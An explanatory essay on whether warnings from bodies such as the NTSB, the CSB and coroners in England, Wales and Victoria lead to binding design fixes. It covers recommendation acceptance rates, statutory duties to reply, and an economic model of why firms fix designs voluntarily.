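# Do regulators' warnings about known design weaknesses lead to binding fixes?

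## What a safety warning without legal force is

Government bodies that investigate accidents, inspect industries and test products regularly publish findings that a design is dangerous. Some can order the manufacturer to correct it, but others cannot. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships, road vehicles and pipelines. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, it tells the organisations it writes to: "We can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) can also only make recommendations about chemical plants. Government institutes have recently begun to test advanced AI models and report weaknesses to the developers. When the body that finds a fault cannot order a fix, it is up to a company, a regulator or a legislature to act, and any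 of them may decide not to.

A *warning* is an official statement that identifies a design as unsafe but does not itself oblige anyone to change it. A warning that also names a remedy and the party that should carry it out is a *recommendation*, and that party is its *recipient*. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* lists federal and state agencies, manufacturers, operators, labour unions and trade associations as recipients, so a recipient may have no direct control over the design. A *known design weakness* is a flaw in the design of a product or system that an official body has already identified in writing. The date of that document provides a starting point for measuring how long the flaw stays in service.

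A *binding fix* is a remedy that a rule, an order or a statute requires, with a penalty for anyone who fails to carry it out. A *duty to reply* is much weaker, because it legally requires an answer to a recommendation by a deadline but allows the recipient to refuse. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must tell the NTSB within 90 days whether the department will adopt a recommendation in full, in part or not at all, and must give reasons for whatever it refuses. The CSB's *Legislative Authority* sets similar terms for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Secretary of Labor, who have 180 days. In 2003 the Labor Department's safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), missed the deadline on a recommendation about reactive chemicals, and it was unlikely that anyone would collect a penalty, according to EHS Today's *OSHA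 Misses Reactive Chemical Deadline* (2003). The duty in Title 49 applies only to the Secretary. The NTSB can only request an answer from everyone else, within 90 days or, for urgent recommendations, 30.

### The ladder from alert to statute

Officials who want a design changed have several instruments, and the table sets them out from the weakest to the strongest.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What the party addressed must do |
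|---|---|---|
| Safety alert | Any investigator or regulator | Nothing. It describes a hazard to whoever may meet it |
| Recommendation | Any investigator or regulator | Nothing, unless a statute gives that recipient a duty to reply |
| Advisory notice | A regulator, writing to the firms or users in its field | Nothing, even if the regulator could have issued an order |
| Formal request for a recall | A regulator with authority over recalls | Nothing yet, though a refusal may start proceedings |
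| Order or rule | A regulator, within its statute and after any finding or hearing that the statute demands | Carry out the remedy or face a penalty |
| Statute | A legislature | Carry out the remedy or, if the statute addresses a regulator, write the rule |

An order usually concerns a particular product or firm, while a rule covers a whole class of them. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues orders called airworthiness directives, which require owners to fix an unsafe condition in an aircraft type.

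A recipient may lawfully ignore anything in the first four rows. A recall request still carries more weight than an investigator's recommendation, because the sender may later order what it now asks for. The best description of how this works is *Procedures for Product Recalls* (1984), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises other agencies on procedure. It drew on a study of the agencies responsible for cars, for food and drugs, and for consumer products. Each agency could order at least one remedy after sale, such as a notice to buyers, a repair or a refund, but firms undertook most recalls voluntarily, on their own initiative or because an agency urged them to.

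The agencies had a practical reason to ask first. A recall prevents injuries only if it comes quickly, and a reluctant firm could defeat it just by using every procedure the law allowed; by the end of a hearing and a court case most of the injuries would have happened. Firms had their own reasons for reluctance, among them the expense, the bad publicity and the risk that a recall would prompt lawsuits. ACUS concluded that agencies should press for voluntary agreements but be willing to use their powers when talks stalled, since even a small number of enforcement actions would encourage other firms to cooperate. (The particular powers have changed since 1984. The bargaining logic does not depend on them.)

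Investigators don't have to move from a warning to a binding rule one step at a time. The CSB may attach a draft rule or order to its recommendation, and the Senate committee that designed the board expected it to do so wherever possible, with a timetable for compliance. The regulator then only has to decide whether to adopt the draft. An investigator can also ask Congress to compel the regulator to act. In 2026 the NTSB objected to a House bill on ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them. The bill would have sent the matter to a negotiating committee and required the final rule to incorporate the committee's recommendations. The board asked the House to direct the FAA's administrator to implement the board's own recommendation instead, which only Congress could do.

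### Three reasons why a warning may lack force

People often speak of "toothless" agencies as if they were all alike, but a warning can lack force for quite different reasons.

The NTSB and the CSB can compel people to provide information about an accident, but they have no power to regulate designs or require anyone to prevent a similar accident. The CSB issues no fines or citations, and it investigates accidents whether or not anyone broke a rule. In *Public Law 93-633* (1975), the U.S. Congress allowed the NTSB to subpoena witnesses and evidence, enter accident sites, and ask a federal court to enforce its demands. Anyone who disobeyed the court could be held in contempt. Each board can also make binding rules, but only about reporting accidents.

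Other agencies do have regulatory power, but only over some of the organizations at risk. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can direct federal civilian agencies to repair a software flaw, but it can only advise a private hospital running the same software. Chemical safety has similar gaps. EPA and OSHA each enforce accident-prevention rules, and the CSB (2026) pointed out that some facilities fall under both sets, some under one and some under neither. A hazard that the law covers at one plant may therefore be left to voluntary good practice at another.

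Other regulators could order the firm they are warning to act, but only after making a legal finding. The statute in the CSB's *Legislative Authority* gives EPA's administrator emergency power to act against a threatened chemical release after determining that there may be an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health, welfare or the environment. Believing that the design is poor would not be enough. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, as ACUS described it in 1984, had to hold a formal hearing before it could order a recall, though its main statute let it go straight to court over an "imminently hazardous" product. Until the agency makes the finding, its letter is only advice, and a firm that refuses to follow it is counting on the agency lacking the evidence, staff or will to go further.

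How a warning could become binding depends on the agency. Congress would have to give the NTSB the power to order fixes, or extend CISA's power to cover companies. An agency that needs only to make a finding can act under existing law. If it does not, either it lacks sufficient evidence or it has chosen not to act.

### Why investigators do not write the rules

Congress deliberately denied the two boards regulatory power. The NTSB began work in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the agencies whose rules it would have to criticise. The 1975 law removed it from the department. Congress reasoned that an investigator must review other agencies' practices and regulations and may reach conclusions adverse to them or their officials, which no body could properly do unless it was "totally separate and independent" from them. The NTSB's *History of The National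 Transportation Safety Board* describes the conflict more mildly, noting that the department runs and regulates much of the transport system and that an accident may reveal deficiencies in that system. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974), lawmakers also wanted the reorganised board to be an advocate of safety, free to argue for it in other agencies' hearings.

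The U.S. Senate's *Clean Air Act Amendments Legislative History*, a 1989 committee report on the bill that created the CSB, states the case most fully. The committee argued that a rule-making agency will be slow to admit that its own rules were too weak to prevent an accident. It will look for violations, because it can act on them, and pass over causes that no rule covers. A known design weakness is often such a cause, because a plant can comply with every requirement and still have a dangerous design. The committee told the new board to consider every contributing circumstance that someone could change. For instance, the board blamed a 2010 toxic release at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, on poor planning, poor communication between operators and deferred maintenance, according to WTOP News' *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical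 disasters* (2026).

The U.S. Senate committee also had a more political motive, because it doubted that EPA would use its new accident-prevention powers if the choice were left entirely to the agency. The committee could have filled the statute with deadlines and lists of hazards, but it thought so much detail might be counterproductive at that early stage. It preferred an outside board that would publish recommendations EPA had to answer, and it called the resulting friction "organizational tension". The original bill would have let EPA and the Labor Department appoint four of the board's five members. The committee gave all the appointments to the President, with Senate confirmation, and barred other officials from reviewing the board's reports before release.

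Another protection is that nobody may use the board's findings in a suit for damages. The committee feared that companies would otherwise hold back information, and it noted that the board would usually work to a lower standard of evidence than a court. A report may state that something was probably a factor, which helps people learn from an explosion but is a poor basis for a penalty. If such findings could compel a redesign, companies would have good reason to contest them as they contest lawsuits, and the board would need slower procedures. Companies are more candid with the boards, and the boards work faster, partly because the boards' conclusions are not binding.

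One benefit of the CSB's independence is that it can publicly oppose EPA. In May 2026, when EPA proposed to rescind or weaken many of its accident-prevention requirements, the CSB filed a public comment defending them, which a division of EPA probably would not have done.

Safety+Health's *Sen. Boxer knocks EPA's actions on CSB recommendations* observed that independence "goes both ways": no agency can tell the CSB what to find, and the CSB cannot make an agency change. Recipients also have to find the money and staff to carry out what the board recommends. Experts quoted in InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* described agencies weighing the expected safety benefit against cost and competing priorities while aviation recommendations waited for years. A statement that the CSB published expressed some sympathy for OSHA, which already had a backlog of unfinished rules and so had little reason to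 promise another that it would probably never complete.

A small body without a regulator's constituency is also easy to cut. Congress authorised the CSB in 1990, but according to the CSB, the board did not begin work until 1998. President Trump has repeatedly proposed abolishing it since his first term, on the ground that it duplicates EPA and OSHA. Chemical Processing's *Congress Considers Drastic Budget Cuts to Chemical Safety Board* reported a House proposal in June 2026 that would have reduced its budget from $14.4 million to about $8.2 million, as its investigators were starting work on a paper-mill implosion that had killed 11 people in Longview, Washington. KIRO 7's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board at risk of losing funding* (2026) reported that the House committee then approved $14 million, which still needed approval from both chambers and the President. The charge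 of duplication has some merit, since several agencies do investigate the same accidents, but it rests on the assumption that a search for violations will find the same causes as a search for everything that went wrong. The Senate committee rejected that assumption in 1989.

### Agreement, redesign and compulsion

A warning can be said to have "worked" if the recipient agreed with it, if the design changed, or if the change became compulsory.

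An invented example shows that a maker's agreement, a design change and a binding rule are separate outcomes of a warning. A safety board finds that the relief valve on a household boiler can freeze shut, and recommends that the maker fit a heated valve. The maker agrees in writing within a month, but no boiler is safer yet. Fourteen months later the factory starts fitting the heated valve, but 60,000 older boilers keep the old part and a competitor legally goes on selling it. Two years after that, the regulator adopts a rule that makes heated valves compulsory, but only in new boilers, and sets a fine for selling one without. The events could also have happened in a different order. The maker might have rejected the recommendation in public and quietly replaced the valve in its next model, or the regulator might have imposed the rule on an industry that had agreed to nothing.

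Official records do not always distinguish these outcomes. The NTSB classifies each recommendation as open or closed, and as acceptable or unacceptable, and it will accept an alternative remedy that meets the same safety objective. Under the CSB's *Revised Board Order 022 Recommendations Program*, its members vote on each recommendation's status and on whether to close it. The *acceptance rate* is the share of closed recommendations that the issuing body judged to have been satisfactorily met. Depending on what the board asked for, an acceptable closure may mean a binding fix, such as a regulator's rule, or only clearer instructions from a manufacturer.

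In September 2022 a de Havilland DHC-3 Otter seaplane crashed near Mutiny Bay, Washington, killing all ten people aboard. A lock ring was missing from the mechanism that adjusts the horizontal stabiliser, so a clamp nut unscrewed in flight and the pilot lost control of the plane's pitch. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent recommendations to the FAA, Transport Canada and the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada. In April 2026 it closed three of them after the manufacturer had revised its maintenance manual and sent operators a message about unapproved seals. The manual now requires mechanics to fit a new lock ring whenever they repair or dismantle the mechanism. The manufacturer had agreed to the recommendations and done what the board wanted, but none of those three actions changed the mechanism's design, and none was an order from an aviation authority.

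## How many recommendations are adopted, and what a duty to reply adds

The NTSB will count the three De Havilland Canada closures as successes in its statistics for 2026, just as it would have counted an order forcing every owner to replace the mechanism. The board's figures are useful only to readers who know what it puts in each category.

Each new NTSB recommendation starts as open, awaiting a response, and what happens next depends largely on the recipient's letter. The board's *Status Explanation* defines a response as acceptable if the recipient plans to do what the board asked, or something else that would meet the same objective. A response is unacceptable if the recipient disagrees, offers an alternative that doesn't persuade the board, or moves too slowly. After an unacceptable response, the recommendation stays open as long as the board thinks its evidence is good enough to ask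 the recipient to reconsider.

A closure counts as acceptable if the recipient did what the board asked, met the objective another way, or did more than the board asked. It counts as unacceptable if the board has concluded that further letters would not change the recipient's position, or if the recipient never answered.

Some closures count as neither. A recipient may convince the board that a recommendation would not work or would create new problems, and the board then records it as reconsidered. A recommendation may also no longer apply, for instance if the company goes out of business. Finally, the board may supersede a recommendation by issuing a new one that contains the old one's essential elements.

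### The 2025 figures

The NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable in 2025, an acceptance rate of 90%, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The rate was 84% for Transportation Department agencies and the Coast Guard (36 acceptable, 7 unacceptable) and 60% for the FAA alone (9 acceptable, 6 unacceptable). The FAA accounted for half of the year's unacceptable closures but only 8% of the acceptable ones. The rate for all other recipients was about 95%.

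The table covers the federal transport agencies with at least one recommendation to count. Its last column gives the recommendations still open at the end of 2025 because the board had rejected the agency's response.

| Recipient | Closed as acceptable | Closed as unacceptable | Acceptance rate | Open, response unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | 5 | 0 | 100% | 62 |
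| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 38 |
| Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration | 0 | 0 | None closed | 12 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration | 3 | 0 | 100% | 6 |
| Federal Transit Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 4 |
| Office of the Secretary of Transportation | 0 | 0 | None closed | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 7 | 84% | 197 |

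NHTSA, which regulates road vehicle safety, had a perfect acceptance rate but also the most unresolved disagreements with the board. The acceptance rate covers only recommendations the board closed during the year, so an ongoing disagreement doesn't affect it until the board gives up and closes the recommendation.

The FAA's 60% is just as fragile. If the board had given up on all 60 open disagreements and counted them as 2025 closures, the FAA would have satisfied it in 9 of 75 cases, or 12%. If the FAA had instead given way on all 60, the rate would have been 92%. Neither outcome is likely, but the range shows how much the published rate depends on leaving out open cases.

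### How refusals, easy requests and alternatives affect the rate

The board can take years to record a refusal. Its annual report lists seven recommendations to federal transport agencies that it closed as unacceptable in 2025. Their reference numbers show that three were issued in 2019, three in 2021 and one, about alcohol testing of civilian Coast Guard staff, in 2012. Until the board closed them, four to thirteen years later, these refusals didn't lower any agency's acceptance rate. The board has a decent reason to wait, since closing a recommendation means it stops trying to persuade the agency. But the board also keeps the acceptance figures, and waiting makes them higher than they would be if it recorded refusals sooner.

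Only one of the seven concerned the design of a vehicle. The board had asked the FAA to require safety assessments of the antiskid systems on future airliners, covering the risk that someone would cross the wires. In March 2023 it told the FAA that a proposed rule on safety assessments would not satisfy the request. The FAA published the final rule in August 2024 without addressing the board's objections, and the board gave up. So the FAA made a binding rule on the subject, but without the remedy the board wanted.

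The NTSB asks for much less in other recommendations. After an anchor struck an underwater oil pipeline off California in 2021, the board asked the federal pipeline regulator to issue an advisory bulletin promoting safety management systems. The regulator issued it in March 2025, and the board presented this among the year's adopted recommendations, although the bulletin didn't require pipeline operators to do anything. After the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, the board asked the county's emergency management agency to update its plans. The revised plan recommends that the agency pass any list of a train's cargo to the incident commander immediately. The agency has no legal authority to make the responding organisations comply, but the board judged the recommendation fully implemented. Both recipients did what the board asked, but "90% accepted" does not mean that 90% of dangerous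 designs were corrected.

Even an easy recommendation may not be adopted. In one of the 2021 recommendations, the board asked the FAA only to tell its inspectors about an accident and remind them of existing guidance on airlines going through upheavals such as mergers or heavy staff turnover. The FAA pointed to a message it had sent to all employees. The board replied that the message predated the recommendation and that the FAA had not emphasised the guidance. It closed the recommendation and classed the FAA's response as unacceptable.

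Accepted alternatives raise the rate too, and the annual totals combine them with full compliance, so readers can't tell how often a recipient did something cheaper or weaker than the board had in mind. An alternative may also be better than the original recommendation, because the recipient knows its own equipment.

The ordinary "superseded" label records no failure, even when a recommendation has gone years without a satisfactory result. In July 2019 the board announced that it had closed a 2004 railway recommendation because a new one had replaced it, and that the new one was still open (NTSB, 2019). Fifteen years had passed without a result that satisfied the board.

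The acceptance rate also leaves out some successes. In 2025 the board recorded 356 "safety actions", which are improvements that follow an investigation without a formal recommendation. After a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track at Norristown, Pennsylvania, the local transit authority cut the speed limit on the approach to terminal stations from 15 to 5 miles per hour. It also fitted portable devices at Norristown that trigger a train's emergency brakes if it overshoots the platform. The authority made these changes while working with investigators, so they were not counted in the acceptance rate.

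### Conflicting counts and the long-run rate

The NTSB has published two sets of totals for 2025. Its *Safety Recommendations* page, updated in August 2026, lists 67 acceptable closures and 9 unacceptable ones, while its annual report lists 113 and 12. In the same note to both sets, the NTSB says it counts a recommendation once when issuing it but counts closures separately for each recipient. It does not explain why the totals differ.

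The urgent recommendations may help explain the difference between the two sources. The annual report lists 16 acceptable urgent closures and the web page lists 3. The gap of 13 exactly matches the report's figure for the board's highway office. One recommendation can go to many recipients (the board issued 131 in 2025, or 302 if each recipient counts separately), so the web page may omit or combine closures from a few large mailings, though this is a guess. The discrepancy hardly affects the acceptance rate, since 67 out of 76 is 88%, but it matters a good deal for counting the improvements the board obtained.

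The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) counts 79 acceptable closures in the twelve months to September 2025 and divides them by type of recipient. Federal agencies accounted for 44 and private companies for only 10, although companies received 39 of the 138 recommendations that the board issued in the same period. The board's overall rate therefore mostly measures how governments and associations respond, and is weak evidence about manufacturers.

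The rate has barely changed over the longer term. *NTSB* (2007), in the aviation trade publication AIN, reports that by January 2007 recipients had implemented 82% of the board's recommendations and 989 were open, the first time since 1975 that the number had fallen below 1,000. The NTSB also gives 82% for the end of 2025, but as a share of more than 13,000 closed recommendations. AIN described its figure as a share of all recommendations issued, so the two may not be strictly comparable. In September 2025, 1,143 recommendations were open, of which 454 concerned highways and 300 aviation.

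The 82% figure is a better guide than the rate for any single year, because it includes refusals that took a decade to record. The 2025 rate also comes from a year with only 113 acceptable closures, compared with the board's average of 188 a year from 2021 to 2025.

### A separate count of recommendations to the FAA

The Arnolt Center for Investigative Journalism at Indiana University and InvestigateTV tried to avoid this problem by analysing the individual records of the NTSB's aviation recommendations since 2000. Of 1,752 recommendations, 1,396 went to the FAA. The board had closed nearly a quarter of those as unacceptable or had superseded them after another crash. A further 187 were open, about a third with an unacceptable response, which is close to the 60 in the board's annual report. Fifteen had been open for more than ten years.

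The journalists' method differs from the board's in two ways. They divided by all the recommendations sent to the FAA rather than by the closed ones, which makes the FAA look a little better, since the same cases would make up about 29% of the closed recommendations. They also counted recommendations superseded after a new crash together with refusals. This makes the FAA look worse, but it is defensible because a recommendation that the board has to reissue after another accident has not yet achieved its purpose. Roughly six in ten recommendations remain after subtracting the refused, superseded and open ones. The board will have closed most of those as acceptable, but some must be cases that it reconsidered or that later events made irrelevant.

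The longest disputes tend to concern smaller operators. In 2016, after a crash in Akron, Ohio, the board asked the FAA to require flight data recorders, and programmes to monitor the data, on charter flights and air taxis. It has since repeated the request five times, prompted by later accidents that killed at least 19 people by InvestigateTV's count. One was the 2020 helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others. The deaths show that the hazard persisted, but recorders might not have prevented every crash, because a recorder helps only if somebody examines the data and corrects what the pilots or the company were doing wrong.

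One recommendation recorded as a failure in the same analysis was partly adopted. In 2006, a Comair jet tried to take off from a runway that was too short for it in Lexington, Kentucky, and 49 people died. The board sent the FAA 11 recommendations, including one to equip all types of commercial aircraft to alert pilots who had lined up on the wrong runway. The FAA made that change for commercial airlines but not for other for-hire flights, so the board closed the recommendation as unacceptable.

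InvestigateTV also searched the correspondence on recommendations where the board had judged the FAA's response unacceptable. At least 29 mentioned cost-benefit analysis, and 90 contained the word "cost". These counts don't show that cost was the deciding factor, but they suggest that many refusals were disputes about cost rather than about whether the hazard existed. The FAA says it agrees with the "vast majority" of the board's recommendations.

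The CSB classifies replies in much the same way, so any adoption rate calculated from its records would need the same caution. Its members close a recommendation once the recipient has supplied evidence of appropriate action, the CSB explains. If a recipient refuses, the CSB keeps the recommendation open when it believes further discussion may change the recipient's mind. It classes silence as unacceptable after 270 days, according to definitions reproduced by J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher. EPA or the Labor Department could therefore miss its 180-day legal deadline by three months before receiving that classification. If Congress adopted the President's proposal to abolish the CSB, nobody would be left to judge the replies to its open recommendations.

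### What American law requires in a reply

The Secretary of Transportation must reply to an NTSB recommendation within 90 days and must supply a timetable if accepting all or part of it. The U.S. Code requires the NTSB to publish recommendations and responses in a free online database. For recommendations about airline operations, the Secretary must also report every year to Congress and the NTSB on unfinished work and recent refusals, and must explain any missed timetable date.

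Congress has changed these requirements several times. In 2002 it ordered pipeline officials to "fully comply" with the duty to reply, so that the NTSB would get timely answers. In 2024 it abolished a separate annual report on the status of regulations. The same law required the NTSB to give the reasons for each unacceptable closure in its own annual report, so the details of the seven 2025 refusals are public.

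In 2025 the Transportation Department's agencies, which have a duty to reply, had a lower acceptance rate than recipients who are free to ignore the board. Leaving out the Coast Guard, which belongs to a different department, the agencies satisfied the board in 27 of 33 closures (82%). All other recipients did so in 86 of 92 (93%). If the duty strongly encouraged adoption, one might expect the agencies to have the higher rate.

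The board often asks federal regulators for new rules, which take years and impose costs on a whole industry, while it may ask a transit authority to rewrite a manual. The annual totals therefore don't show that the duty to reply discourages recipients from acting. A fair test would compare similar requests to similar recipients with and without the duty, which can't be done with these totals. They do show that a legal deadline isn't enough by itself to bring about compliance.

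The FAA's letters on the six recommendations that failed in 2025 show that a reply may not have to contain much. The agency gave reasons in every case, but the board did not get what it wanted in any of them. In five, the FAA maintained that its existing practice or steps already taken were enough. It used almost the same paragraph, about its preferred interpretation of the term "aerial work", to answer three recommendations on sightseeing flights and similar operations. In the sixth, on antiskid systems, it said that the department's guidance on communications during rule-making prevented it from discussing the board's objections.

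### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

England and Wales have a broader duty to reply. Coroners there investigate violent, unexplained and certain other deaths. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to anyone who may be able to act. Recipients must reply in writing within 56 days, according to the Chief Coroner's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, and the duty covers private companies and charities as well as public bodies. The reply must describe what the recipient has done or explain why it proposes to do nothing.

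Coroners can identify risks but cannot specify remedies, unlike their counterparts in Australia and New Zealand, according to the law firm TLT. A Prevention of Future Deaths report is therefore a warning, not a recommendation, as those terms are used here. The recipient has to choose the remedy, which makes it harder to say later that it failed to comply.

Many recipients do not answer. Patient Safety Learning reports that the Preventable Deaths Tracker, a project at King's College London, found that 1,495 reports (28%) had received no response and another 741 (14%) only a partial one. The other 58% had a full set of replies. The Ministry of Justice's *Summary of Rule 43 reports and responses* records that the duty to reply within 56 days has applied since July 2008.

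Smaller studies have found lower response rates. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* examined coroners' reports on deaths involving drugs that prevent blood clots. Health service organisations answered 60 of the 118 reports they received (51%), and answered only 38% of the 118 on time. Government bodies answered 5 of 17 and professional bodies 4 of 21. The organisations best placed to change practice across the country also did poorly. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines, answered 2 of 8, and the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers in England, answered 2 of 6. The regulator of medicines and medical devices received one report and did not answer it. These numbers are too small to rank the organisations, but they don't suggest that bodies with wider powers take the duty to reply more seriously.

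Some recipients who appear not to have replied may have sent replies that were never published. *Preventable deaths involving opioids in England and Wales, 2013–2022*, which covered 219 deaths, found published replies from fewer than half of the recipients. Its data could not distinguish recipients who had not replied from those whose replies had not been published.

Officials have tried to shame bodies that don't reply. In January 2025 the Chief Coroner, who leads the coroner service, named 37 bodies that had failed to answer reports in 2024, and called the list a "badge of dishonour"; 17 of them worked in healthcare, according to Ashfords' *Dodging the ‘badge of dishonour’* (2025). The law firm described this as the first such list from a Chief Coroner, though the Ministry of Justice had published its own list of overdue replies in 2012. The Chief Coroner's lists now appear every six months,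 and *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) covers replies due up to 14 June 2026. These lists are more reliable than a search for missing documents because coroners' offices confirm that the replies have not arrived.

An organisation may still reply without committing to anything. Baker and colleagues (2023) read 210 institutional responses to 214 reports on deaths connected with mental health between 2010 and 2020. According to the summary of their findings in *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services*, organisations sent generic answers that did not address the coroner's concerns, cited existing policies that would not have prevented the deaths, or shifted the blame. These replies resemble the FAA's letters, although the FAA was writing to technical specialists who could contest its answers.

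English coroners have no comparable second step. Patient Safety Learning reports that they cannot ask further questions or demand progress reports, and that no official body monitors what recipients do after replying. The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of future deaths report and response publication process* (2026) sets a presumption in favour of publishing reports and replies, partly so that promises of change can be "enforced". Any enforcement would have to come from bereaved families, journalists or a regulator with its own powers.

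Little is known about whether all this saves lives. Mitu, Elsayed and colleagues noted how little evidence there was on the procedure's effectiveness when they set out to review published analyses of reports about mental health and suicide (*Does Regulation 28 Prevent Future Deaths?*, 2026). Most of the research concerns medical care, where the weakness is usually a missed appointment or a poor record rather than a faulty product. A manufacturer told that its machine is dangerous might respond differently.

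### Coroners' recommendations in Victoria

The Australian state of Victoria has both a duty to reply and coroners who can name a remedy, which makes it a closer parallel to the NTSB. Sutherland and colleagues (2014), in *What happens to coroners’ recommendations for improving public health and safety?*, surveyed 153 organisations that had received recommendations there. The 90 that completed the survey (59%) had received 164 recommendations from 74 cases involving 86 deaths. Regulators and other statutory authorities made up 28% of the respondents, government departments 24% and healthcare institutions 16%. Transport accidents were the leading cause of death, at 24%.

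Coroners had asked for measures including education programmes, better documentation, new regulations, changes to the built environment and preventive devices. Only some of these would alter a design. A single uptake rate for Victoria would therefore have the same flaw as the NTSB's, because it would count a new leaflet the same as a new safety barrier.

The survey also relied on organisations to describe their own conduct, and four in ten did not take part. Organisations that ignored a coroner may well have ignored the survey too, so the results probably make recipients look more responsive than they were. The survey covered only one system, in which replies were compulsory, so it cannot show what organisations would have done without that requirement.

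### Letters or changed designs

On this evidence, a duty to reply does not reliably lead to design changes, and in England and Wales it does not even reliably lead to replies. None of the studies compares the same kind of recipient with and without a duty, so a duty could still have a modest effect on designs. A large effect would be surprising, because a recipient can easily meet the requirement by describing what it already does.

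A duty to reply makes refusals easier to examine if someone competent reads the replies. Because the FAA had to explain itself, the NTSB could point out that the staff broadcast the FAA offered as its response predated the recommendation. Congress can look up the 197 disagreements and ask the agencies about them. An English coroner who receives an equally poor reply cannot pursue it and can only send it to the Chief Coroner, who publishes most of the replies.

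The speed of a response seems to depend more on the circumstances than on the deadline. In March 2025, after the midair collision near Washington that killed 67 people, the board sent the FAA urgent recommendations about helicopter routes. The Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, although the law required only a written reply.

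## Why companies act on warnings they are free to ignore

Most of the recommendations the NTSB closed as acceptable in 2025 had gone to recipients with no duty to reply. When a manufacturer without that duty fixes a design, it does so mostly for financial reasons.

Economists have modeled how a polluter decides whether to cut its emissions voluntarily when a law might soon force it to. With small changes, their models also describe a company deciding whether to act on a warning about a dangerous design.

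### The decision as an inequality

In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter bargaining over how much pollution the polluter will cut. Both know that if the talks fail, the legislature may impose a cut by law. With only one polluter, there is always an agreement that leaves both sides better off, and the polluter generally agrees to cut more when legislation is more likely. In their 1998 journal article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, they assumed that neither side can change the probability of legislation.

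The polluter's side of the bargain appears in full in Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*. A company accepts an agreement only if the agreed measures cost no more than it expects to pay without one. That expected cost has two parts: the probability of a law times the cost of obeying it, and the probability of no law times the cost of whatever the company already does. If it does nothing yet, the second part is zero. The company therefore agrees when the voluntary measure costs less than the probability of a mandate multiplied by the mandate's cost. (A *mandate* is a binding fix that a regulator or legislature might impose.)

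A company that leaves a known danger in its product also risks paying more to the people it injures, and it may lose customers who hear about the warning. With those two costs added, the company fixes the weakness voluntarily if

*F* < *p* × *M* + *L* + *S*

where *F* is the cost of the voluntary fix, *p* the probability of a mandate, *M* the cost of complying with the mandate, *L* the extra liability the company expects if it waits, and *S* the sales it expects to lose.

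In an invented example, a voluntary fix would cost a company $40 million and a mandated one $60 million, because the regulator would set the deadline and choose the method. Waiting would add $10 million in expected liability and $5 million in lost sales. If the company puts the chance of a mandate at 30%, the expected cost of waiting is 18 + 10 + 5 = $33 million, less than the cost of a voluntary fix, so it waits. At 50%, the expected cost is 30 + 10 + 5 = $45 million, so it acts. The two options cost the same when the chance is about 42%. Without any risk of lawsuits or lost sales, the company would wait until the chance of a mandate reached about 67%.

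An agency that can't order a fix can still affect every term on the right-hand side. When the NTSB wrote to De Havilland Canada about the Otter seaplane, it also wrote to the FAA and Transport Canada, which can issue orders. A letter to the regulator may do more to persuade a manufacturer than a letter to the manufacturer, because it raises *p*.

A company has less reason to act on a warning when the mandate is likely to be slow. Suppose the mandate in the example would take five years to arrive and the company discounts future costs at 8% a year. The $60 million is then worth about $41 million today, and even at a 50% chance of a mandate the company expects to lose $35 million by waiting, so it waits. A regulator whose rules take a decade has a weak threat even if everyone is sure the rule will come. However, a company that dislikes risk may pay extra for certainty and act sooner than expected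 costs alone would justify.

### Doing just enough to avoid a rule

The inequality leaves out partial fixes, which a company can usually choose. For example, the company can print a warning label instead of fitting a guard, or fit the guard only to new models. Fleckinger and Glachant examined what happens when a company makes a partial improvement on its own before the regulator decides what to do.

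In their model, the regulator has to persuade the legislature to pass a law, which takes staff, evidence and time that the agency could spend on other problems. The harder it works, the more likely the law is to pass. If a company has already removed part of the danger, a law would achieve less, so the regulator makes less effort and the law becomes less likely. The economists call this the preemption effect.

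The size of the effect depends on the costs. In the invented example below, a complete remedy costs the company $60 million, and a partial one costs $60 million times the square of the share completed, so the first steps cost much less than the last. The first steps also benefit the public most. Each additional percentage point of probability that a law will require the complete remedy is harder for the regulator to obtain than the one before. The last column shows the company's expected total spending, weighted by the chance that such a law passes and the chance that it doesn't.

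| Share of the remedy carried out voluntarily | Cost of that share | Remaining chance of a mandate | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% | $30.0 million |
| 20% | $2.4 million | 32% | $20.8 million |
| 35% | $7.4 million | 21% | $18.5 million |
| 50% | $15.0 million | 12.5% | $20.6 million |
| All | $60.0 million | 0% | $60.0 million |

The company does best by carrying out about a third of the remedy, which costs a little over $7 million and cuts the chance of a mandate by more than half. Doing more would cost more than the further drop in risk is worth.

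Whether the public benefits from this depends on what the regulator would have done otherwise. If its only alternative is to seek a law, the partial fix is an improvement, because there was an even chance of getting nothing. But if the regulator can also negotiate, the partial fix reduces how much it can obtain. In the same example, a company that had done nothing would accept an agreement costing up to $30 million, enough for about 71% of the remedy. Once it has done 35%, it expects to pay only $18.5 million without an agreement, and will not agree to more than about 55%. Fleckinger and Glachant prove the general result that self-regulation leaves society worse off when it comes before a voluntary agreement and better off when legislation is the only alternative.

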